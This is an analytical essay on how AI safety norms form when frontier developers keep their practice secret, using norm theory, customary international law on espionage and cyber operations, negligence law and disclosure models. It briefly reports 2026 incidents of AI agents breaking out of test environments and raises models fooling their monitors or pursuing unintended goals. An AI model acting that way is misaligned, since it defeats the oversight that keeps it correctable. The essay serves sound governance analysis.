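# How safety norms for frontier AI form when developers' practice is undisclosed

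## What a safety norm is and what developers keep secret

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws cover part of their conduct, and safety norms cover much of the rest. A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a developer should or should not do, which people maintain through approval and criticism whether or not a law backs it. For example, people in and around the industry broadly expect a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it and to say something publicly about the results. But developers keep much of the conduct covered by these norms secret, so rivals, regulators, researchers and customers have to guess how far anyone complies.

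### The two expectations behind a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), gives a definition precise enough to show where secrecy does its damage. She reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules, whose penalties (if there are any) run from gossip to ostracism. The formal version, in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, takes a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that the rule exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on condition that two beliefs hold:

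- an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people in P follow R in situations of type S;
- a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people in P think one ought to follow R. Some people also need to believe that those others may reward or punish them.

People differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will follow it too. Each person only has to believe that the number of followers has passed her own threshold; she doesn't have to know the true number. A norm can therefore exist while few people follow it, because many would comply if they thought that enough others did.

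Norms of this kind matter where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs always defects, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower prefers mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and lastly cooperating alone. That player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects.

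In a game between two developers, cooperation could mean delaying a launch until the safety tests are finished. Norm-following managers will wait if they expect the rival to wait and will otherwise launch, so the outcome can change even if nobody's values do. Bicchieri writes about individuals, so applying her theory to companies with investors and legal departments extends it, though the extension is fairly natural. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one firm's hidden conduct can decide whether "enough" of them comply.

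People ordinarily form empirical expectations by watching what others do over a long period. When conduct is private, they judge it by its consequences, which Bicchieri points out can easily mislead them. For example, a norm against premarital sex can look intact because there are few teenage pregnancies, when the real explanation is contraception. Similarly, a year without a public AI disaster would not show that developers were careful, because careless developers could have been lucky.

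Normative expectations hold up better under secrecy, because people can still learn what others approve of from executives' interviews, company policies and researchers' open letters. These are evidence of what people say one ought to do, but not of what they do. Secrecy also weakens sanctions, since critics can only punish what they can see, and a developer that complies only to avoid criticism has little reason to comply in private. As a result, in Bicchieri's words, "public endorsement of the norm may coexist with considerable private deviance."

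In a footnote she suggests that norms on private behaviour may outlast others because nobody observes compliance directly, and may then decay very quickly once the public learns how widely they are violated. If she is right, the apparent stability of a norm among secretive companies is poor evidence that they follow it.

The guesses can also be too pessimistic. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Developers may make the same mistake about one another, and cut corners to keep up with rivals they wrongly believe are doing so.

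### Practice, stated position and belief

A developer's practice (what it does), its stated position (what it says in public that it does, will do or finds acceptable) and outsiders' beliefs about its practice can all differ at once. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the public position that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Outside experts, meanwhile, had a different worry, that the companies were choosing their own reviewers. The account of the private talks rests on anonymous sources and the talks were still moving, so it is good evidence of a gap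 between the companies' stated positions and their practice, but weaker evidence of where the companies ended up.

Outsiders often cannot find out what a developer's practice is. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique (recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers several times) and that less of the model's thinking would be visible as a result. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported both the fears of outside experts and the assurance of OpenAI's chief scientist that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Readers had no published design to check either the fears or the assurance against.

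### What developers publish

Most of what developers say about safety appears in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many topics, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), hallucinations, deception of users, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

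It also has about 28 pages on monitorability. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from that text. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) note in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that overseers can also look at a model's actions or its internal activity, but that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well.

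Anthropic publishes unusually concrete threat intelligence reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes one from September 2026 that includes the case of a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. These reports mostly cover what customers did with the models, and contain much less about the developer's own conduct.

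### What they usually keep back

A model's architecture is how its layers fit together and how information moves through them. Developers guard it more closely than almost anything else. When Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, it excluded model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

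Developers also say little about training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task and receives a reward for success, so the choice of what to reward shapes how it behaves, including whether it learns to cheat. The Astra system card's section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, which leaves little room to specify what a large training programme rewarded.

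Developers also say little about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the card's section on the subject in two sentences, which say that the company has been using the models under controls similar to those for outside users. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, calls its own description of the practice speculative because outsiders lack insight into it, and suggests, as an intuition, that internal systems could run with fewer safety constraints than public ones.

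*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that show what information is missing, including whether models run for seconds or days without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. Developers have disclosed some relevant details. OpenAI has said that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has said that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what developers should make public about it.

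The gap matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists theft of the model, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues unintended goals on the company's own computers. A norm that calls for tests before public release does little about any of these. Bicchieri describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They avoided situations in which the norm of reciprocity applied, so they never broke it. Whatever its motives, a developer that keeps a model in-house for months is likewise outside the situation in which a norm about release applies.

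By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the safety of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Her report, as relayed in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, described the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

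A near miss is an episode in which a model did something it should not have done but no serious harm followed. AI developers do not customarily report near misses the way aviation does, though OpenAI's alignment research site now has a page for "Misalignment Reports and Notices". People outside a developer cannot tell what fraction of its near misses such a page includes.

### Why they keep it back

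The most obvious reason for secrecy is competition. A better architecture could decide who wins an enormously valuable market, and even small details can help rivals. Charnock and colleagues observe that naming the family a model belongs to might alert competitors to a new training run well before release. According to Reuters, the companies also feared that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post on unpublished work, cites interviews in the self-driving car industry in which participants treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and their companies were reluctant to share crash data. Secrecy can also be defended on public-interest grounds, because if one developer announced that it had shifted much of its computing power to automated research, the others might feel compelled to speed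 up.

Security is a separate reason for secrecy. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model. METR argues for more openness but grants that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection. Publishing a detailed account of a safeguard can also help people who mean harm get past it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model might use it too. The forum post accepts other reasons for withholding work, for example that a piece of safety research would make other developers' models more powerful.

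Legal exposure is another reason for secrecy. A company that reveals how little human oversight its internal models have may attract a regulator's attention. Disclosure also leaves a record against which outsiders can check later claims, which Charnock and colleagues consider a benefit but a company's lawyers may consider a liability. Concern for reputation can also discourage publication. One former OpenAI policy researcher told the post's author that it was "much harder" to publish on a problem without also publishing a solution. Accounts from inside OpenAI differ. Steven Adler, who has left the company, recalled pushback against research that drew attention to extreme risks, while Leo Gao, who worked there, said that most such research was published. The post suggests that most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons, above all lack of time.

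These reasons make a strong case for hiding weights and working attack methods. It is much harder to see how a rival or a thief would benefit from learning roughly what share of training changes a human reviews. Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone why a developer is withholding something, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

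Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This would meet most of the objections, though they concede that it cannot remove the risk to reputation. It would help oversight more than norms, because a regulator would learn what a developer does but rival developers would see only the summary. Rivals' compliance depends on what they expect other developers to do, and the summary alone would not show them that unless the regulator or third party also published a verdict they believed.

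### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about how norms form under these conditions comes in very different kinds. Legal doctrine on custom shows what courts and states accept as proof of a shared practice, including practice that the parties conceal. Formal models are used to work out what developers would do if they reasoned in a specified way, not to observe what they do. In experiments, researchers know the hidden truth and can watch how people respond to silence or exposure, although the participants are seldom executives with a product to launch. Studies of safety frameworks and system cards measure stated positions. Case histories, such as those of the dispute over Astra's design or the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, describe how a particular practice became known. Accounts from insiders and journalists get closer to everyday practice, but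 they depend on witnesses who had their own reasons to talk. Outside assessors can examine practice directly, on terms that the developer largely sets. Disclosure laws produce statements that a developer might never have volunteered.

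## What law makes of custom when conduct is secret

States faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. No world legislature writes rules for states, so much of international law grew out of custom, but a good deal of what states do, especially spying, is secret. International lawyers have therefore had to decide whether conduct that nobody admits to can help make a rule. Judges in negligence cases face a related question when they ask whether a company took the precautions usual in its industry.

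### How practice becomes law

A rule of customary international law requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the acceptance of that practice as law. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, completed in 2018 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how to identify both. The practice must be widespread and consistent, though not all states need take part and no minimum period applies. States must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Many acts of diplomatic courtesy, for example, are performed regularly but create no law, because states do not consider them compulsory.

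General practice and *opinio juris* roughly match Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. But lawyers look for evidence of the practice itself, while a norm in her sense can rest on mistaken beliefs about what others do.

The consistency of state practice matters as well as the number of instances. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019), a study of the law on spying, cites a case about the seabed off Newfoundland. The Supreme Court of Canada found about 15 instances of states claiming rights over their continental shelves by 1949, but the claims differed on how deep and how far out the rights went. The court decided that no customary right had formed by then. By the same standard, if several AI developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities but set different thresholds, they have less of a shared practice than their similar wording suggests.

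### Two rules on secret acts

The Commission wrote in its commentary on Conclusion 5 that practice "must be known to other States (whether or not it is publicly available)". The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had been stricter in Principle 5 of its 2000 statement on custom: "Acts do not count as practice if they are not public."

Read literally, the two rules differ over conduct that other governments know about but the public does not. Suppose a government describes its naval patrols to a dozen others in confidential notes. The notes meet the Commission's condition, but they fail the Association's unless one reads "public" broadly enough to include messages between governments. Similarly, a group of AI developers could brief one another privately on their internal safeguards. They could form accurate expectations about one another, and a norm could develop among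 them, without outsiders knowing whether it existed or what it required.

Both rules assume that custom forms through claim and response. A state that acts openly in effect claims that its conduct is lawful. Other states can accept the claim, protest against it, or exempt themselves from the emerging rule by objecting persistently while it forms. They cannot respond to conduct they don't know about, so if secret acts counted, states could be bound by rules they had no chance to refuse.

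Secrecy also leads lawyers to use substitute evidence. In *Tadić* (1995), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to identify customary rules of war, but armies kept observers away from the fighting, withheld information and sometimes spread falsehoods. The judges therefore relied more on official military documents. This was sensible for deciding a case, but a military manual is evidence of what an army tells its soldiers to do, which may differ from what they do. Researchers who study developers' safety frameworks because they cannot see inside the companies face much the same problem.

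### Why espionage has not created an exception

Almost every state spies, and spying often breaks existing rules, such as those that protect airspace, territorial waters and embassies. Many scholars have argued that so common a practice must have created exceptions to those rules. Navarrete and Buchan disagree because most spying takes place in secret, so other states cannot respond to it as a legal claim. They accept that the practice is extensive, and cite Nicaragua's complaint of 996 American overflights in ten months of 1984, reports that foreign submarines entered Swedish waters at least 93 times between 1962 and 1980, and a list of 38 diplomatic missions that the United States had targeted, which the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

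Navarrete and Buchan argue that even if secret practice counted, *opinio juris* would be missing. Governments accused of spying deny it, refuse to confirm or deny it, call it a mistake or defend it on non-legal grounds. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* (1986) that courts should generally treat conduct contrary to a rule as a breach of it. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, explains that an exception can emerge only if a state claims one and other states share the claim in principle. Some scholars find the missing public practice in national laws that authorise intelligence agencies to work abroad, but Navarrete and Buchan knew of no such law that expressly listed espionage among an agency's own permitted functions. They add that secrecy prevents an operation from changing the rules by which others judge it, but doesn't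 make the operation illegal.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has drawn the opposite conclusion from the victims' reactions. He thinks it implausible that routine cyber theft of data violates sovereignty, because the practice is so common and legal condemnation of it so muted. Under the Commission's Conclusion 10, states can accept a practice by staying silent, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. As the second part of the post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog points out, a government that hasn't discovered the theft of its files hasn't accepted anything. The post leaves open when states that merely watch others being spied on should speak up.

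Secrecy alone is a weaker objection than it seems, because governments know in general terms that they spy on one another. In 2013 Tony Abbott, then Australia's prime minister, told parliament that every government gathers information and knows that every other government does too. That arguably satisfies the Commission's test for spying as an activity, though not for particular operations. The missing claim of legal right is harder to answer, since Abbott was describing what governments do, not asserting that the law lets them bug an embassy. Similarly, everyone may know that AI developers use unreleased models in-house even though no developer has publicly defended a particular level of supervision as enough.

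### Compliance that nobody sees

Hidden conduct may also be better than outsiders suppose. In *The Secret Life of International Law*, Bethlehem (2012) drew on his five years as principal legal adviser to the UK Foreign Office. He thought that lawyers who look only at visible conduct often cannot say reliably what the law is. He still agreed that conduct must in one sense be public, because otherwise other states cannot predict it or object to it.

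His example was the international force in Afghanistan, with about 130,000 personnel from 50 states. Each government had to decide what the Security Council's authorisation of "all necessary measures" allowed. Their combined readings would have been weighty evidence of the law, but governments generally kept their legal advice to themselves. Restraint is even harder to see. If ministers drop an operation because their lawyers advise against it, outsiders see no action and don't learn why. The same is true when a developer quietly abandons a training run on safety grounds.

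Visible restraint can mislead too. Bethlehem noted that governments sometimes hold back to avoid political risk, without believing that the law requires it. An AI developer that delays a launch may likewise be trying to avoid bad publicity. Outsiders cannot check Bethlehem's account, and he stressed that his remarks on covert activity were hypothetical. He gives good reason to expect some hidden compliance, but no way to estimate how much.

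### What a covert actor gives up

In *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, Alexandra Perina (2015), a lawyer in the US State Department, examines how a state's secrecy affects its own influence. She starts from a scenario, reprinted in Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)*, in which a strike in East Africa kills a man with ties to a terrorist group. Some reports suggest that the United States was responsible, American officials decline to comment, and other sources blame local rivals acting for another government. Human rights groups and academics denounce the strike as unlawful.

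If the United States did carry out the strike and believed it lawful, it cannot explain the facts or its legal reasoning without admitting responsibility. The public record therefore consists largely of speculation and criticism, and other governments have little else to rely on when they decide whether to object. By keeping its conduct secret, the state loses an opportunity to reinforce or develop the law and, in Perina's account, leaves that to third parties.

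She allows that a state that breaks a rule secretly may damage it less than one that breaks it openly, because an act that nobody has defended makes a poor precedent. But she also argues that unacknowledged conduct weakens the law. Once observers suspect that states quietly ignore a rule, they begin to doubt that it binds anyone, and it may fall into disuse. The two effects are compatible, and the second probably grows as suspicion spreads, much as Bicchieri suggests for norms on private behaviour.

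American drone strikes came close to her scenario, because the press reported them widely while the CIA refused to discuss them. The law review article *The covert use of drones* concluded that the strikes might well be lawful, but that outsiders could not reach that conclusion while the agency withheld its guidelines and legal reasoning. Critics could attack individual strikes in detail, but officials responded only in general terms. Introducing Perina's article on the website Lawfare, Anderson (2015) cited a 2012 speech by the CIA's general counsel that covered domestic law well but international law only lightly. Three years later, Anderson wrote, the government still had not given a robust statement of its views on covert action under international law.

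The Snowden leaks fit Perina's argument less well. According to the Leiden blog, leaked conduct becomes state practice only if the state acknowledges it, because until then other states have no claim to answer. The Commission's wording is looser, since a convincing leak does make conduct known to other states. But the leaks pushed several governments to admit publicly that they spied, so exposure can end the silence Perina warns about. These admissions were too scattered to establish a rule.

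Perina therefore seems right about who gets to speak while a state stays silent, but the critics' version doesn't necessarily prevail. A powerful state, or a company with a product everyone wants, may lose the public argument and carry on anyway. OpenAI's partial acknowledgement of the reports about Astra's design put the company somewhere between the two cases.

### How states came to publish positions on cyber operations

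Cyber operations are at least as secret as older kinds of spying, yet many states have begun to publish their views on the law that governs them. A government can do this without admitting to any operation, so it can partly avoid Perina's problem.

In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. Debate then turned to how it applies, as Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) recount in their chapter *International law*, and a later group failed to reach consensus in 2017. Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, had already set out an American view in a 2012 speech. Brian Egan, who later held the same post, urged all states to publish their own views so that expectations could settle.

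In December 2018 the United Nations General Assembly asked for a new expert group and for an annex to its report containing national contributions on the subject. The contributions were voluntary, but the request gave governments a place to publish, a date to aim for and some assurance that others would publish too. The United Nations published the contributions as the *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). Contributors included Australia, Brazil, Estonia, Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan and Kenya. Australia's entry ran to about 14 pages and Kazakhstan's to about one.

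In an address to the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers, the lawyer Agnes Kasper said that 35 states and two international organisations had published positions by September 2025. Some dated from as early as 2012, but she saw a clear trend only from about 2018 or 2019. With the common positions of the African Union and the European Union, the total covers more than 100 countries. But a common position can conceal the reluctance of individual states. ComplexDiscovery, citing a survey from early 2026, reported that 17 NATO members had issued their own positions, ten more were covered only by the EU's text of November 2024, and five had published nothing.

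Kasper helped write a handbook for governments that want to draft a position. It draws on closed discussions with 77 officials from 46 states. When asked why they wanted a position, officials often cited the dangers of not having one: non-state actors might fill the gap, richer countries might set the terms for everyone else, and other governments might mistake silence for consent. These dangers are close to those that Perina describes. *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that governments also found a published position useful for transparency at home.

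Practical help and deadlines seem to have mattered too. The EU trains officials from other countries to develop a position. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reported that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea all released theirs shortly before the last session of a UN working group in 2025. Kasper lists several things that hold governments back, including lack of capacity, lack of political will, and a wish to keep secrets or preserve room for manoeuvre. Officials who joined a project on writing positions were probably keener on the idea than most, so her evidence is better on why states publish than on why others don't.

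Gronke and Steinbrecher describe disputes that have continued despite publication, over whether existing law is sufficient or whether, as Russia and several other states argue, a new treaty is needed. Lawyers also disagree about the legal status of a published position. Most of those at Kasper's meetings thought it could express *opinio juris*, but some objected to treating it as practice as well, because one document would then supply both elements of a customary rule.

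A government can publish a careful account of sovereignty in cyberspace without disclosing what its own hackers have done. AI developers could similarly state how much human supervision an internal model needs, or what changes to its readable reasoning they would consider unacceptable, without publishing the model's design. The record of cyber law suggests that organisations will state such positions when someone asks all of them the same question and sets a deadline, but that they are much less likely to then disclose their practice.

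### Custom in negligence law

Negligence law deals directly with companies, and it gives their customs a more modest role. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the US east coast, and two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led a prudent master to seek shelter. The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy, partly because he found that radios had become almost universal on such vessels.

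On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand read the evidence differently and found no general custom, because he thought only one line had equipped its tugs with receivers. He still upheld the judgment against the tugs' owner. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new and available devices. Some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

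American courts still broadly follow him. A company can offer its compliance with common practice as evidence of due care, and someone it has injured can offer its departure from that practice as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. A court that cannot establish what the practice is can therefore still compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Hand later expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss.

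Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving the safeguard out would be negligent even if no rival used it. But for many AI risks, nobody has reliable estimates of the probability or size of the harm. Judges and juries would depend heavily on expert witnesses, who would often know the industry only from its published documents.

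A court can also order parties to reveal their practice. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, a plaintiff can obtain a developer's internal records and sometimes those of its competitors. If a party deliberately destroyed evidence, the judge may let the jury assume it was unfavourable to that party. But discovery usually starts only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Judges often seal trade secrets, and most cases settle, so a court may learn about a developer's practice without the developer's rivals or the public finding out.

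A careful developer will struggle to show that it followed industry custom if its rivals conceal equally careful conduct.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Under the Commission's Conclusion 4, corporate conduct does not create customary international law, though it may prompt or record the practice of states. The publicity requirement therefore does not apply directly to AI developers, and a secret practice could still support a norm among the people who know about it. The reasoning behind the requirement carries over more easily, because developers and their critics cannot object to, copy or improve on a practice they have never heard of, and their silence about it is not approval.

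There are nearly 200 states, so a customary rule can hold even if many of them are silent, as long as the practice of the rest is widespread and representative. A norm among a handful of developers has no such margin. But companies in so small a group may learn a good deal about one another through private meetings and staff who change jobs, so a norm among them may rest on better information than outsiders have. The Commission's rule similarly allows for practice that is known to other states but not to the public.

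Governments can also compel developers to disclose their practice, a power nobody has over governments. The UN could only invite states to explain how they thought the law applied to hacking, whereas a legislature can require a company to publish its safety policies, as some AI disclosure statutes now do, and can let a regulator demand its internal records. Developers' secrecy lasts partly because lawmakers permit it. A developer that doesn't state its position voluntarily risks having lawmakers eventually decide which questions it must answer.

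## Models of voluntary disclosure and of hidden rule-breaking

Lawmakers can force developers to disclose, but economists have shown that firms will disclose almost everything voluntarily under certain strict conditions. AI developers meet few of these conditions. Disclosure also has uncertain effects on safety norms, because developers may learn that their rivals are more or less careful than they expected. Small worked examples help explain both when firms disclose and how disclosure affects norms, because changing one number at a time shows which assumption a result depends on.

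### Why silence gives a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a box of apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside, while buyers can see only that the box holds up to 100. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

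Suppose five AI developers have safety quality scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on some agreed scale. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers, investors and regulators know the five scores but not which developer has which. They credit a developer that publishes its score with that score, and a silent developer with the average score of the silent group. Each developer wants as much credit as it can get.

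| Developers still silent | Credit for silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

Economists call this chain unravelling. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the audience can work out its score anyway. The developers need not go through the rounds one at a time, because each can predict the outcome.

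Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport them. His proof also applies to the five developers, whose scores add up to 300. An audience with correct expectations may misjudge one developer, but its errors must cancel out, so the credit it gives must also add up to 300. No developer has to accept less than its true score, since it can always publish. If no developer gets too little credit and the total is right, none can get too much. Milgrom described the buyers' attitude as "extreme skepticism", meaning that they assume a salesman withholds only very unfavourable information.

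Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for competing sellers, because a good one will want to stand out. He found it more remarkable that the result also holds for a monopolist with a new product and no repeat customers, the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. A developer far ahead of its rivals would therefore face the same pressure to disclose. Under Grossman's assumptions, mandatory disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Frontier developers withhold a great deal, so some of those assumptions must fail for them.

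### What a cost of disclosure changes

Publishing usually has a cost, as developers' reasons for secrecy show. Verrecchia (1983) showed that firms facing such a cost publish only news good enough to outweigh it.

Suppose publishing lowers each of the five developers' payoffs by the equivalent of 25 points. The developer at 100 would get 75 by publishing and 60 by staying silent, so it publishes. The average of the silent group falls to 50. The developer at 80 would get 55 by publishing, so it publishes too, and the average falls to 40. The developer at 60 would get only 35 by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the developers at 20 and 40. All three receive credit for 40.

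A silent developer could now be reckless or perfectly respectable. The audience overrates the worst developer by 20 points and underrates the one at 60 by the same amount. Smaller changes in the cost matter as well:

| Cost of publishing | Who publishes, starting from general silence | Credit for silence |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 20 |
| 10 to 20 | 60, 80, 100 | 30 |
| 20 to 30 | 80, 100 | 40 |
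| 30 to 40 | 100 | 50 |
| over 40 | nobody | 60 |

If leaving out sensitive details cut the cost of publishing from 25 to 15, the middle developer would publish. This gives some support to the proposal by Charnock and colleagues that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators.

A cost of 25 also allows a second stable outcome. If the audience already expects the developer at 60 to publish, it will value a silent developer at only 30, the average of 20 and 40. The developer at 60 then does better by publishing, which leaves it with 35 after the cost. Only the audience's expectations differ between the two outcomes; the developer's conduct and costs are the same. An expectation that respectable developers publish can therefore sustain itself once it exists, although it won't arise automatically from general silence.

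One developer's openness can also discourage another's. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) studied several parties who each try to influence the same audience. They found that, under some conditions, when others disclose more, a party has less reason to disclose if disclosure costs money, but more reason if concealment does. The result is relevant to questions on which several developers hold similar evidence, such as whether a training method makes a model deceptive. Each may leave the expense of publishing to the others, unless concealment could also cost it money through penalties or a leak.

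### Other breaks in the chain

A firm may have nothing to report. Milgrom pointed out that buyers in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested relaxing that assumption. Dye (1985) relaxed it for firms that may not have received any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which a seller tests a product and the tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or none.

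Uncertainty about whether a developer has results can protect a bad one. Suppose publication is free again, but each of the five developers, whatever its quality, has an even chance of having no conclusive results. Developers with results of 60 or more publish them. The silent developers are those without results, whose average quality is 60, and those hiding a 20 or a 40. A rational audience should rate a silent developer at (2.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40) / 3.5, or about 51. A developer that knows it scores 20 gains 31 points by staying silent. If the chance of having no results falls to one in ten, a developer with a 40 publishes too, and the rating for silent developers falls to about 34.

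A law that made every developer run the same tests would therefore lead developers to disclose more even if publication stayed voluntary, provided outsiders knew that the developers had run them. At present, outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

Unraveling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's assurance that its internal models run under strong safeguards is more like the boast. The developer at 20 can give the same assurance as the one at 100, so a sensible audience gives neither extra credit. It could give credit for a precise claim that an outside assessor has confirmed.

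Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see. A car maker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers have reason to suspect a car that comes with only a partial warranty. AI developers could similarly accept liability for specified harms. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas the harm from an AI model also depends on how customers use it. A warranty against catastrophe would also be worth little, because no company could pay for the damage.

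Even checkable results can mislead if there are too many to absorb. In a variation on his model, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only some of the available data. The salesman then presents the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Readers of a system card could apply the same rule to tests that the developer left out, but they would first have to know which tests it could have included.

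Finally, the audience has to notice silence and hold it against the firm. Suppose the audience keeps assigning every silent developer a score of 60, the average of all five. The developers at 80 and 100 still gain by publishing, but those at 20 and 40 can stay silent and be overrated indefinitely. Experiments can test whether real people are this trusting. Many customers may also not care about safety scores, in which case a developer gains nothing by publishing a good one.

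Audiences may also disagree about what counts as good news. Some investors might welcome a design that makes a model reason faster, while safety researchers object that less of its reasoning is readable. Unravelling requires everyone to rank the developers in roughly the same order. Developers sometimes publish more than they have to, as OpenAI did with figures on pretraining, but this puts pressure on other developers only if people then think less of those that don't.

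### How a norm can fail through pessimism

If developers disclose, they change what others believe about them, and Bicchieri's norms depend on such beliefs. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models what happens when people have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of a group they must see join in before they join too.

His main example is a crowd of 100 in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd is almost identical, but only one person riots because nobody is willing to be the second.

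Granovetter described the process with the equation r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower. The crowd settles where F(r) = r. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does, since a newspaper would have blamed a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

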